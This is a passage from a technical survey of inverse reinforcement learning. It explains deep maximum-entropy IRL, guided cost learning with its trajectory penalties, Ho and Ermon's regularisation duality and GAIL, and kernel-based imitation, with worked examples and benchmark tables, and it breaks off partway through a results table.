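Σ (expert's visits to s − model's expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ,

with the sum running over all states. The difference in visits shows which states need a higher reward. The derivative ∂r(s)/∂θ shows how much each weight affects the reward of state s, and *backpropagation*, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, calculates it. Each round of training has four steps:

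1. Compute the reward of every state with the current network.
2. Plan with those rewards under the maximum-entropy model.
3. Calculate how often the resulting policy visits each state, and subtract this from the expert's visits.
4. Pass the differences back through the network and adjust its weights.

The driver chose the motorway on three trips out of four. If the current model predicts two out of four, the differences are +0.25 for the motorway and −0.25 for the back roads. Training can change the rewards of these roads only by changing the network's weights, which also changes the reward of any other road with similar hidden features.

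If the network has no hidden layers, ∂r(s)/∂θ is the list of features of s, and the sum is the expert's average features minus the model's, so the linear method is the one-layer case.

Extra layers make the fit less predictable because training may stop at a local optimum. When each action has only one possible outcome, fitting a reward that is a weighted sum of features is a convex problem, but fitting a network is not. A more flexible network also has to match the expert more closely. With the 22 road features in the taxi study, training stops when the model's average for each feature matches the expert's. A network that could set every state's reward separately would overfit by exactly matching how often the expert was recorded visiting each state.

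The planning step still covers every state in every round, as it does in GPIRL. But the network computes a reward equally fast no matter how many demonstrations it learned from, whereas GPIRL slows down as its inducing points accumulate. Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that this makes networks a better choice for robots that keep collecting data.

### Weight decay

Their only explicit penalty is *weight decay*, which penalises the squared length of the weight vector, as maximum margin planning does. This limits how much the reward can vary less directly in a network than in a weighted sum. For example, if one unit multiplies its input by 1 and the next layer multiplies the result by 1, changing these weights to 10 and 0.1 leaves every reward the same but raises the sum of their squares from 2 to about 100. Finn and colleagues say that penalties on the weights are often insufficient for networks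 because different weights can have drastically different effects on the cost.

Weight decay can also bring back the zero reward. Suppose a network has two hidden layers of one unit each and the same positive weight w on all three connections, so that a feature value of 1 earns a reward of w³. If each unit of reward improves the fit by 1 and decay subtracts 0.05 times each squared weight, the objective is w³ − 0.15w². When w is below 0.1, increasing it lowers the objective, so training shrinks the weights to zero. With a single-layer reward, the objective is w − 0.05w², which increases as w rises from zero, so training moves a small weight away from zero. In this example, starting the deeper network with w above 0.1 avoids the problem.

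### Objectworld and Binaryworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared a network with two hidden layers against the linear maximum-entropy method and GPIRL. The simulated experts made random moves 30 per cent of the time. On objectworld, where the reward depends on being close to two colours at once, the linear method again failed to represent the rule. GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network needed more demonstrations to match it.

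Adding irrelevant colours had little effect on either method, but the network overfitted slightly more. The researchers attributed this to the network's capacity to fit noise and proposed stronger regularisation as future work. They did not publish the numbers behind the comparison.

They also designed *Binaryworld*, the grid that Jin and colleagues later used to test their deep Gaussian process. Each square is randomly blue or red, and its features are the colours of the nine squares in the 3-by-3 block centred on it. The reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise.

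No single colour says much about this reward. The best weighted sum of the nine colours accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in reward across the 512 possible patterns. A kernel has a different problem. Suppose the learner has to predict the reward for a pattern with four blue squares, whose true reward is 1, from the rewards of similar patterns:

| Squares that differ | Number of patterns | Their average reward |
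|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 84 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 126 | 0.48 |

The patterns most similar to a given pattern can be misleading about its reward. GPIRL's kernel can't treat patterns that differ in two squares as more alike than patterns that differ in one, and its relevance weights don't help because all nine squares matter equally. Two patterns can even differ in eight squares and still have the same reward, if each has four blue squares and no square is blue in both.

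A network can represent the rule easily because it can count. If n is the number of blue squares and h(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the reward is

h(n − 3) − 3h(n − 4) + 3h(n − 5) − h(n − 6).

Each h is one hidden unit, so four units are enough.

With 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the reward accurately. GPIRL was right for some of the patterns that appeared in the demonstrations but inaccurate for patterns that did not, and its reward was too smooth. It would have needed many more demonstrations to cover all 512 patterns. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested a method by Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim that builds features by joining conditions with "and". This method did poorly because it would have needed a separate combination for almost every pattern.

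Binaryworld was designed to be hard for kernels, just as objectworld was designed to be hard for weighted sums. An engineer who knew that only the count mattered could supply it as a feature, which would make the problem easy for GPIRL. The network's advantage is that the engineer doesn't need to know this in advance.

### Later comparisons of the three families

In *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in a simulated market where an expert trades against three other agents. When the expert's reward was a weighted sum of the features, a linear model, GPIRL and a neural network all recovered it. When the reward was an exponential function that also penalised holding a large position, the linear model failed. GPIRL and the neural network succeeded, and the network did best as the number of samples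 grew.

Their method, though, first estimated a separate reward for each state in the demonstrations, then fitted a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, to those estimates. The result therefore reflects the two-stage procedure as well as the choice of a network.

A more flexible reward model does not always lead to better policies. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of −½d², where d is the distance between a state's features and one learned point in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the volume around a point grows exponentially with distance. On objectworld with 50 objects, this reward led to better policies than either a weighted sum or the deep maximum-entropy method, on both the original maps and new ones.

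Rusu and colleagues also fitted the models to the paths of visitors in a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The hyperbolic reward, which had 15 parameters, predicted the paths best, while the network had 1,601. But the final comparison used only four paths, so it is weak evidence about the ranking, and the 18 training paths are very few for a network. They did not include GPIRL in either test.

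### Replacing designed features with learned ones

In the earlier objectworld and Binaryworld tests, the network received features that already contained the relevant information. Wulfmeier and colleagues then replaced these features with a map of which object, if any, was on each square. The first two of the network's five layers used *convolutional filters*, small sets of weights applied at every position on the map. In Binaryworld, one 3-by-3 filter covers exactly the nine squares that determine a square's reward.

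The network needed more demonstrations than it had with the designed features, but approached the same performance. It couldn't have done better, because the true reward was calculated from those features. The filters also restrict the reward by forcing it to follow the same rule everywhere and to depend only on nearby squares, which suits both of these worlds.

In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) gave the approach a harder test with driving. They recorded 13 people driving a converted golf cart on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes for a year, and extracted more than 25,000 paths of about 15 metres each. The network's input was a map of 100 by 100 cells that gave the average height in each cell, how much the height varied, and whether the laser scanners could see the cell. The penalty on the network's weights, the *elastic net*, combines their absolute and squared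 sizes.

They compared the learned costs with a cost map that engineers had designed for the same vehicle. Each map classified paths as safe or unsafe, with a threshold strict enough to reject every path in a set of artificial collisions. At that threshold, the designed map wrongly rejected 44 per cent of the paths that people had driven. The best network, which combined fine and coarse views of the map, rejected 21 per cent. A simpler network rejected 47 per cent, and one that used only the coarse view rejected all of them.

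The best network also performed better with a faulty sensor. When one laser scanner had a small error in its tilt, the designed map showed obstacles that weren't there and rejected 97 per cent of the drivable paths, compared with 53 per cent for the network trained on the faulty data.

However, all the learned maps blurred the costs around obstacles. The researchers explain that people mostly drove down the middle of the path, so the network learned to recognise drivable ground but had little data on exactly where obstacles began. They suggest adding artificial collisions as negative examples.

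Their comparison doesn't show whether a network beats a weighted sum of good features. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) provides that test for route planning. The features included predicted travel time, distance, speed limit and road type. These are the results for the maximum-entropy method in nine cities, measured by the share of recorded routes that the planner reproduced exactly:

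| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3,900 | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 45.4% | 49.6% |
| Separate reward for each link in the road graph | 360 million | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Network plus separate rewards | 360 million | 50.1% | 54.9% |

The network alone adds very little, presumably because the engineers had already chosen good features. Most of the gain comes from giving each link its own reward, with a penalty on absolute values to keep most of them small. These rewards can correct errors in the map, such as a road in Nottingham that was marked private because it had a gate, even though the gate was never closed. However, they don't help estimate the reward of a road that nobody has driven.

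### Guided cost learning

The deep maximum-entropy method needs a list of states and their transition probabilities, which nobody has for a robot arm handling objects. Finn and colleagues avoid this by using samples to estimate Z, the term that makes the maximum-entropy model's probabilities add up to one. With a cost c instead of a reward, Z is the total of exp(−c) over all possible trajectories. Guided cost learning draws M trajectories τⱼ from a known distribution q and minimises

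average cost of the demonstrations + log[(1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ)].

Dividing by q(τⱼ) corrects for the fact that the sampler produces some trajectories more often than others.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of q. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories, one with a cost of 0 and the rest with a cost of 10. The true Z is about 1.045. Ten trajectories drawn uniformly have a 99 per cent chance of missing the zero-cost one, and the estimate is then 0.045, which is 23 times too low. If q gives the zero-cost trajectory a probability of one half, ten draws miss it about once in a thousand attempts.

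A sampler that misses cheap trajectories lets the cost network leave mistakes uncorrected, because a low cost in an unsampled region doesn't affect the objective. Guided cost learning therefore improves the sampler along with the cost:

1. Run the current policy and record a few trajectories.
2. Add them to all the earlier samples.
3. Adjust the network to make the demonstrations cheap relative to the samples.
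4. Improve the policy a little for the new cost, and return to step 1.

If the network mistakenly assigns a low cost to some region, the policy tends to move there, and the next update can then raise the cost of the trajectories sampled there. Adversarial training, which researchers applied to imitation in the same year, alternates in a similar way.

Finn and colleagues found that when each update used only a few samples, the method's objective could decrease without limit and often did. The network can keep raising the cost of the samples while the cost of the demonstrations stays low, which lowers the objective without teaching the network anything more about the task. Their remedy is to include the demonstrations among the samples, so that the estimate of Z can't fall towards zero while the demonstrations still have low cost.

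### Two penalties on how costs change

Keeping the objective bounded doesn't prevent overfitting. In a simulated task where an arm had to push a peg into a hole, the learner had 2,000 time steps of data (20 demonstrations of 100 steps each) and a cost network with about 16,000 parameters. A network that size can fit the demonstrations with a cost that jumps up and down from one time step to the next. Such a cost is hard to plan with because its slope at any point is a poor guide to the direction of the goal.

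Finn and colleagues therefore penalise the behaviour of the cost along a trajectory instead of relying on the size of the weights. Writing cₜ for the cost at step t, their *local constant rate* penalty is

Σ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]².

It is zero when the cost changes by the same amount at every step, and it applies to both demonstrations and samples. The *monotonic* penalty applies only to demonstrations:

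Σ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]².

They describe its purpose as making the cost fall at every step. As printed, though, it only penalises rises of more than 1. With +1 in place of −1, it would require a fall of at least 1 per step, which fits the description better, so the sign may be a misprint. The difference affects which costs the penalty discourages:

| Cost at five successive steps | Constant rate penalty | Monotonic, as printed | Monotonic, with +1 |
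|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 | 64 | 0 | 3 |
| 6, 4, 7, 5, 2 | 51 | 4 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The last row shows the degenerate case, in which the cost is the same everywhere. Neither printed penalty discourages this, so only the fit to the demonstrations can rule it out. The version with +1 does discourage it, for much the same reason that maximum margin planning requires the human's route to beat the alternatives by a margin.

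Finn and colleagues tested the penalties on peg insertion and on a simpler reaching task, each with two initial controllers. Without the constant rate penalty, the results were clearly worse in all four settings, and the arm failed to get the peg into the hole. The monotonic penalty helped in three of the four. Both tasks consist of reaching a target, which suits the assumptions behind the penalties.

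### When progress is not steady

The constant rate penalty assumes that the task has no sudden changes in cost. This is wrong for a driver who must slow down within two car-lengths of the police, and for a plate that is safe until it hits the rack too hard. The penalty also depends on timing. If the cost is proportional to the distance from the goal and the demonstrator pauses halfway, the cost stops falling and then starts falling again, and the penalty applies to both changes.

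The penalty can help even when its assumption is false. The true cost in the peg task was wd² + v log(d² + α), where d is the distance from the target and w, v and α are constants. The logarithm rewarded precision near the hole, so the true cost need not change at a steady rate. The penalty still helped, probably because an approximate cost that a planner can follow is more useful than a closer fit to the demonstrations that is too jagged to use.

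The monotonic penalty assumes that every step of a demonstration brings the task closer to completion. This can be true even when a step moves away from the target. For example, a car that rocks back and forth to escape from a valley can have a steadily falling cost if the cost depends on speed as well as position. But a cost can't fall at every step if the demonstration returns to a state it has already visited. This excludes driving laps, patrolling a building and any other task that repeats.

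It also excludes many successful demonstrations that contain a mistake. In an example from *Grana* (2026), a robot loses a screw, picks up a drill, carries it to the empty hole, puts it back and returns for the screw. The robot moves for 19 seconds without progress on inserting the screw, then succeeds. If the cost had to fall throughout, carrying the drill to the empty hole would count as an improvement. Removing failed demonstrations would not exclude this one, because it ends in success.

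Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, find that methods which learn from the order of events in successful demonstrations still often assume that later states are closer to completion. They warn that robots can undo earlier progress, and that a single image may not show which parts of a task are finished. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) also points out that states from different stages can look alike. It sets its progress targets from human labels for stages and errors, which requires more work from people but doesn't assume that progress is steady.

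### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues also tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a robot with two arms. People guided one arm by hand to record 20 to 30 demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a dish rack. The researchers' own hand-written cost for this made it move too aggressively and crack a plate. In the other task, it had to pour almonds into a cup that it could locate only by camera. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, also estimates Z from samples but doesn't improve its sampler:

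| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: policy trained with the cost | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, simpler cost | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The pouring percentages are the share of almonds that landed in the cup. The simpler cost function was quadratic in the same inputs, meaning it was a weighted sum of those inputs and their products. It failed completely, so the pouring task needed a more flexible cost function, at least with these inputs.

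The cost network received two visual features from a separate network, which had already learned to compress the camera images into a few points, instead of learning its own from the demonstrated behaviour. The researchers tried to learn a cost directly from pixels but failed. They concluded that the problem was too underdetermined and probably needed penalties designed for images.

The drop from 84.7 to 34 per cent shows that the finished cost had captured little of the pouring task. The policy trained alongside the cost did well with the cup in new positions because the cost kept adapting to what the robot did there. When the researchers fixed the cost and trained a new policy on it, most of the almonds missed. They say such costs explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest that for hard tasks one can keep the policy and discard the cost. The robot still gains a useful skill, but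 this gives up the transfer to new situations that was a main reason for learning a reward.

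## 2016: restricting the class shown to be one kind of regularisation

People who only want a policy, as with Finn and colleagues' almond-pouring robot, may not need to learn a cost first. Ho and Ermon found that learning a cost and then planning with it produces the same policy as directly keeping the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's. The penalty on cost functions determines how closeness is measured. Restricting costs to a class, such as weighted sums of features, is one such penalty, so linear, kernel and neural-network methods can all be compared by how they measure the difference between the two occupancy measures.

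### Inverse reinforcement learning with a penalty

Ho and Ermon start from the maximum-entropy model and use costs, so lower is better. The learner picks the cost function c that maximises

−ψ(c) + min over π of [cost of π − H(π)] − cost of the expert.

Here ψ is the penalty, and H(π) is the policy's *causal entropy*, the discounted total of −log π(a | s) along its path, which is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. The expression is high when the expert's behaviour has a low cost and every alternative has a high cost. A planner then finds the policy that minimises cost minus entropy.

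The penalty must be convex, meaning that the penalty on the average of two cost functions is never higher than the average of their penalties. Finn and colleagues' penalties on how costs change along a trajectory meet this condition. Weight decay on a neural network generally doesn't, because the network may be able to compute two cost functions but not their average.

Ho and Ermon prove that the resulting policy minimises

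ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. The function ψ* is the *convex conjugate* of the penalty:

ψ*(x) = max over c of [Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) − ψ(c)].

It finds the cost function that makes the mismatch x look as expensive as possible, after subtracting the penalty for using that cost. With a single state-action pair, c and x are just numbers, and some common penalties give the following results:

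| Penalty on the cost c | Resulting charge for a mismatch x |
|---|---|
| None | 0 if x = 0, otherwise infinite |
| 0 if c is between −1 and 1, otherwise infinite | \|x\| |
| β\|c\| | 0 if x is between −β and β, otherwise infinite |
| ½λc² | x²/(2λ) |

A weaker penalty on costs makes the method penalise a mismatch more severely. The third row shows the result that Ziebart and colleagues took from Dudík and Schapire.

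### Why the two procedures agree

The proof treats the problem as a game. One player chooses the learner's occupancy measure ρ to make

L(ρ, c) = Σ (ρ − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) − H(ρ)

as low as possible, and the other chooses c to make it as high as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the cost player moves first and the planner replies. In the matching problem, the policy player moves first and the conjugate works out the reply. The argument that the order makes no difference has four steps:

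1. Each policy has exactly one occupancy measure, and each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so the first player can choose ρ directly. The average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid.
2. L is strictly convex in ρ, because the total cost is a weighted sum of occupancies and −H is strictly convex. It is concave in c, because ψ is convex.
3. A minimax theorem, the kind of result that Syed and Schapire also relied on, then gives both orders of play the same value. The ρ from one order and the c from the other form a *saddle point*, where neither player can gain by changing their choice alone.
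4. At a saddle point, ρ is a best reply to c. Strict convexity means that each c has only one best reply, and planning with c finds it. Both procedures therefore return the same policy.

The last step depends on the entropy term. Suppose a car can reach any of three lanes immediately and the cost is the same in all of them. Without the entropy term, every mixture of lanes is optimal, including the expert's, so a planner could stay in the left lane for ever.

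### The learned cost when the match is perfect

If the penalty ψ is smooth, its slope at each state-action pair equals the remaining mismatch there, ρ_π − ρ_E. This is why the model in the motorway example, which had a penalty of 0.1 times the absolute weight, stopped 0.1 short of the recorded share.

If the learner matches the expert exactly, the slope is zero, and the learned cost is the one with the lowest penalty. If the penalty is on the squared size of the costs, the learned cost is zero everywhere, which is the degenerate cost again. When the entropy term keeps the learner from matching exactly, the small mismatch that remains reflects what the expert prefers. With a weak penalty, even a tiny mismatch can produce a large cost.

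Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) study systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*. They show that without a penalty, a saddle point recovers the expert's policy, but several costs may do so. They therefore require a *strongly convex* penalty, one that curves upwards at least as much as some parabola, which leaves a single saddle point and so a single cost.

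*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that with a strongly convex penalty, the error in the learned reward is at most the gap between the learner's and the expert's occupancies, divided by the penalty's curvature. But the proof assumes that the two match perfectly at the saddle point, so the error is measured against the reward with the lowest penalty. If the penalty is on squared size, that reward is zero, and the bound only shows that the learned reward shrinks to zero as the learner approaches the expert. A strongly convex penalty is useful for an algorithm because it makes the learned reward unique, but the designer's choice of penalty partly determines what that reward is.

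### No penalty

Without a penalty on the cost function, any mismatch with the expert's occupancy measure makes the objective infinite, so the learner must reproduce that measure exactly. Each learned cost then penalises visiting a state-action pair more often than the expert does. Ho and Ermon point out that classic methods, such as Ziebart and colleagues', repeatedly adjust these costs and then solve a full planning problem with the new ones. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* still searches over costs in this way, and proves that its objective is regular enough for gradient descent with a fixed step size.

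Exact matching imposes one constraint per state-action pair, which is too many in a large environment. It also forbids every pair that the recordings happen to miss, as with the unrecorded gap in the left lane.

Matching the recordings as closely as possible can lead a learner to reject an action it saw the expert take. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) proves this with a two-state example. The expert's first action leads to either state with equal probability, and the system then stays where it is. The alternative action in state 2 always leads back to state 2.

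Suppose half of all episodes start in each state but, by chance, 70 per cent of the recordings end up in state 2. A learner that copies the expert ends up in state 2 50 per cent of the time, while one that takes the alternative action on four-fifths of its starts in state 2 ends up there 70 per cent of the time. The mismatch in actions counts once but the mismatch in states counts at every later step, so in an episode of four or more steps the learner that ignores the expert matches the recordings more closely overall.

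### A linear class and the failure of apprenticeship learning

When the penalty excludes every cost function outside a chosen class, its conjugate is the largest amount by which the learner's cost exceeds the expert's under any function in the class. Apprenticeship learning minimises this quantity. If the class contains all weighted sums of the features with a weight vector of length at most 1, the quantity is Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature expectations. Apart from the entropy term, their method is therefore inverse reinforcement learning with this penalty. The entropy term matters less as the designer allows larger weights.

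Ho and Ermon use this to explain why apprenticeship learning can fail to imitate. The method in effect encodes the expert's behaviour as one cost function from the class, and planning has to recover it from that function alone. If no function in the class explains the expert well, the encoding loses information that planning can't restore.

Suppose a cook seasons soup with either salt or soy sauce, each half the time, and never uses both or neither. Two features record the seasoning, so the four possible soups are (0, 0) for neither, (1, 0) for salt, (0, 1) for soy sauce and (1, 1) for both. There is only one decision, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each soup.

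A bad learner makes unseasoned soup half the time and uses both seasonings the other half. Its average features are (0.5, 0.5), the same as the cook's. Every weighted sum of the features therefore gives both the same average cost, so the linear gap is 0.

With the entropy term, the linear method learns a cost of zero for every soup. Planning with that cost makes each soup 25 per cent likely, so half the learner's soups have the wrong seasoning. The learner still satisfies Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, because it does as well as the cook under every reward in the class. But if the true reward is 1 for using exactly one seasoning, the cook earns 1 on average and the learner only 0.5. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the learner already matches the cook's true averages.

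Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give the same explanation for the failures of linear methods. They wanted realistic simulated drivers for testing self-driving cars, and chose a method that doesn't confine the cost function to a few hand-written terms. However, those terms had also let engineers build in knowledge about driving, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to supply some of it separately by modifying the reward.

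### The adversarial penalty

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows almost any cost function but doesn't demand an exact match. Theirs requires every cost to be negative and averages the following quantity over the expert's state-action pairs:

g(c) = −c − log(1 − eᶜ).

The penalty is lowest, at 1.39, when the cost c is −0.69. It rises to 2.45 at −0.1 and goes to infinity as c approaches zero. It also rises when c is very negative, reaching 5.01 at −5. The average covers only pairs that the expert visits, so a negative cost of any size on other pairs adds no penalty.

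The formula looks arbitrary until one writes the cost as c = log D, where D lies between 0 and 1. The penalty then becomes −log D − log(1 − D). Substituting this into the conjugate cancels one term, and each state-action pair contributes

ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D).

This is the standard score for a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the learner. The cost of a pair is log D, which is about −0.1 when D is 0.9 and about −2.3 when D is 0.1. The learner therefore lowers its cost by visiting pairs to which the discriminator assigns a higher probability of having come from the expert.

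The best possible discriminator is D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E). After scaling both occupancy measures to add up to 1 and dropping a constant, the charge for a mismatch is

KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m),

where m is the average of the two measures and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far p is from q. Ho and Ermon call this sum the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, although many authors use the name for half of it. It is 0 when the measures are identical and 2 log 2, or about 1.39, when they never overlap. The cook and the bad learner never make the same soup, so their gap is 1.39, the maximum.

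The penalty for departing from the recordings is finite even for behaviour they don't contain. If a learner spends a tenth of its time on unrecorded state-action pairs and otherwise matches the recordings, the penalty is only 0.07. Without regularisation of the cost function, it would be infinite.

The adversarial penalty is still smallest for a learner that reproduces the sample exactly, which includes never visiting state-action pairs absent from the sample. The penalty therefore weakens the incentive to overfit but does not remove it. In practice, much of the protection against overfitting presumably comes from using neural networks for the policy and discriminator, because training a network on one state also changes its output for similar states.

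Ho and Ermon also show how to turn classification losses other than the logistic loss into penalties, provided the loss is convex and always falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer. Each loss leads to a different measure of distance between the learner and the expert.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The resulting algorithm is *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data, such as images, and another tries to tell them from real data. In GAIL, the policy produces the data. Each round has three steps:

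1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that it separates these pairs from the expert's more accurately.
3. Adjust the policy slightly to lower its total cost, using log D as the cost.

GAIL updates the policy with *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one step. Guided cost learning fits a simple model of how the robot moves, whereas GAIL learns by trial and error without one.

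When the policy matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every state-action pair the expert visits, so they all have the same cost. GAIL's final cost is therefore a poor candidate for transfer, and Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator only as a local cost that guides the policy's improvement. Cai and colleagues call the method notoriously unstable, and later researchers added further constraints to the discriminator.

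Researchers have since adapted this approach to recordings of the expert's states without the actions. *Learning from Observation* (2025) lists adversarial training as one of two main ways to match occupancy measures in that setting. It warns that matching how often the expert visits each state doesn't generally ensure similar behaviour.

### Kernel classes

A kernel defines a class of costs between those built from a few hand-chosen features and an unrestricted cost. *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* (Kim and Park, 2018) uses weighted sums of kernel functions, c(z) = Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, z), and limits of such sums. The squared length of such a sum is Σ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), taken over all pairs i, j, and the class contains every cost with a length of at most 1. This is Abbeel and Ng's restriction with a kernel in place of the list of features.

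The largest difference in average cost under this class is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. Its square has a simple formula:

(average similarity within the learner's data) + (average similarity within the expert's data) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

Under the kernel exp(−½ × squared distance), a soup has similarity 1 to itself, 0.61 to a soup that differs in one seasoning and 0.37 to one that differs in both. The average similarity among the cook's soups is (1 + 0.37)/2 = 0.68, and it is the same among the bad learner's. Each of the learner's soups differs from each of the cook's in exactly one seasoning, so the average similarity between the two sets is 0.61. The squared gap is about 0.155, so the gap is about 0.39.

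Up to scale, the cost that produces this gap is a soup's average similarity to the learner's soups minus its average similarity to the cook's. The cost is about −0.2 for a soup with exactly one seasoning and +0.2 for a soup with both or neither, which is the rule that the weighted sum couldn't express.

The kernel determines which differences the class can detect. A linear kernel compares only average features, which gives Abbeel and Ng's method. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 also compares averages of products of features, such as how often a soup has both seasonings. The Gaussian kernel can distinguish any two occupancy measures. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) calls such averages *moments* and treats imitation as matching them.

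### When the recordings miss something

The soups so far assumed that the learner knew the cook's true probabilities. Suppose it has seen the cook only once, making soup with salt. Consider four learners that each make only one kind of soup, and compare them with this recording:

| Learner's soup | Does the cook ever make it? | Linear gap | Kernel gap | Jensen-Shannon gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
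| Neither | No | 1 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| Both | No | 1 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| Soy sauce | Yes | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The kernel gives unseasoned soup a similarity of 0.61 to the recording and soy-sauce soup 0.37. It encodes the assumption that similar soups have similar costs, which is wrong here. The linear class leads to the same error. The Jensen-Shannon gap treats all three unrecorded soups alike, so it avoids this error but doesn't help the learner choose between them.

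A different cook might like salt and not care about soy sauce. Soup with both seasonings would then be a good guess, and the kernel would correctly place it closer to the recording than soy-sauce soup is. The learner can't tell from the recording which cook it is watching.

With only four soups, more recordings soon solve the problem, because the chance that five recordings of the original cook are all the same is only 1 in 16. But a robot with continuous positions and speeds will never have recordings of most state-action pairs, so its method always has to assume something about those pairs.

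### Kernel costs and Gaussian processes

The kernel class is closely related to the Gaussian process rewards from 2011. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a Gaussian process predicts a function from noisy values, its average prediction is identical to the result of *kernel ridge regression*, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on the function's squared length. The two match when the strength of the penalty equals the noise variance divided by the number of observations.

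GPIRL's term −½uᵀK⁻¹u is likewise minus half the squared length of its predicted reward. In the police example, the squared length was about 2.3, so the reward would have to shrink by about a third to fit in Kim and Park's class.

If the kernel is fixed and every state has an inducing point, the duality theorem shows that GPIRL's penalty in effect makes the policy minimise n/2 times the squared kernel gap, minus entropy, where n is the number of demonstrations. The gap can therefore be large when there are few demonstrations, but the match has to become closer as they accumulate. Kim and Park's hard limit on length doesn't adjust in this way. The theorem doesn't cover GPIRL's search for a good kernel, which was the source of GPIRL's bonus for a zero reward.

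The kernel gap is defined as the largest difference over all costs of length at most 1. Kanagawa and colleagues show that it also equals the root-mean-square difference when the cost is drawn at random from the Gaussian process. Over many such draws for the four soups, the cook and the bad learner would typically differ by 0.39, whereas with a linear kernel they would never differ.

The draws are rougher than the functions in the class, and when the class is infinite-dimensional, a draw lies outside it with probability one. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that kernel regression can still learn such functions at the best possible rate if the penalty weakens suitably as data accumulates. They therefore consider it misleading to call the class a "hypothesis space". This also favours soft penalties, though like Wilson's polynomial example it comes from regression.

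### Linear methods without a planner

To test GAIL, Ho and Ermon needed linear methods that could handle large tasks. Abbeel and Ng's loop solves a new planning problem in every round, which is impractical for a simulated body with many joints. Jonathan Ho, Jayesh Gupta and Stefano Ermon had removed this obstacle earlier in 2016 in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*.

Their algorithm uses a formula to find the worst cost function for the current policy, then improves the policy a little and repeats. For Abbeel and Ng's class, the worst weights point in the direction of the gap between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations. If the learner's feature expectation is 2 below the expert's for the middle lane and 1 above for each of the other two, the weights are −0.82 for the middle lane and 0.41 for each of the others, which gives the middle lane a lower cost.

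The new algorithm finds only a local optimum, but this seems to reduce performance only slightly. On 64-by-64 grids, its learned policies achieved at least 98 per cent of the performance of a method that finds the global optimum. On a grid with 65,536 states, the new algorithm took about 4 minutes and the global method about 10.

The researchers also tried Levine and Koltun's three driving styles, giving the learner 610 numbers from simulated sensors instead of full knowledge of the road. They judged the driving to be close to the human's, but the aggressive learner averaged 148 km/h against the human's 158, and the evasive one 110 against 150. They end by suggesting that a class large enough to distinguish any two occupancy measures could allow exact imitation, which GAIL was designed to provide.

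### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two linear methods on nine simulated tasks. Three were the classic problems of balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot) and driving a weak car out of a valley. The other six used a physics simulator and ranged from a reaching arm to a humanoid with 376 observation dimensions and 17 action dimensions. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on the true costs, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs.

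The scores below come from the paper's appendix, rescaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the expert 100. They are for the smallest number of demonstrations in each task:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Linear, Abbeel and Ng's class | Linear, Syed and Schapire's class | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 29 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Acrobot | 1 | 56 | 54 | 95 | 98 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 62 | 98 | 83 | 97 |
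| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4 | 21 | 27 | 101 |
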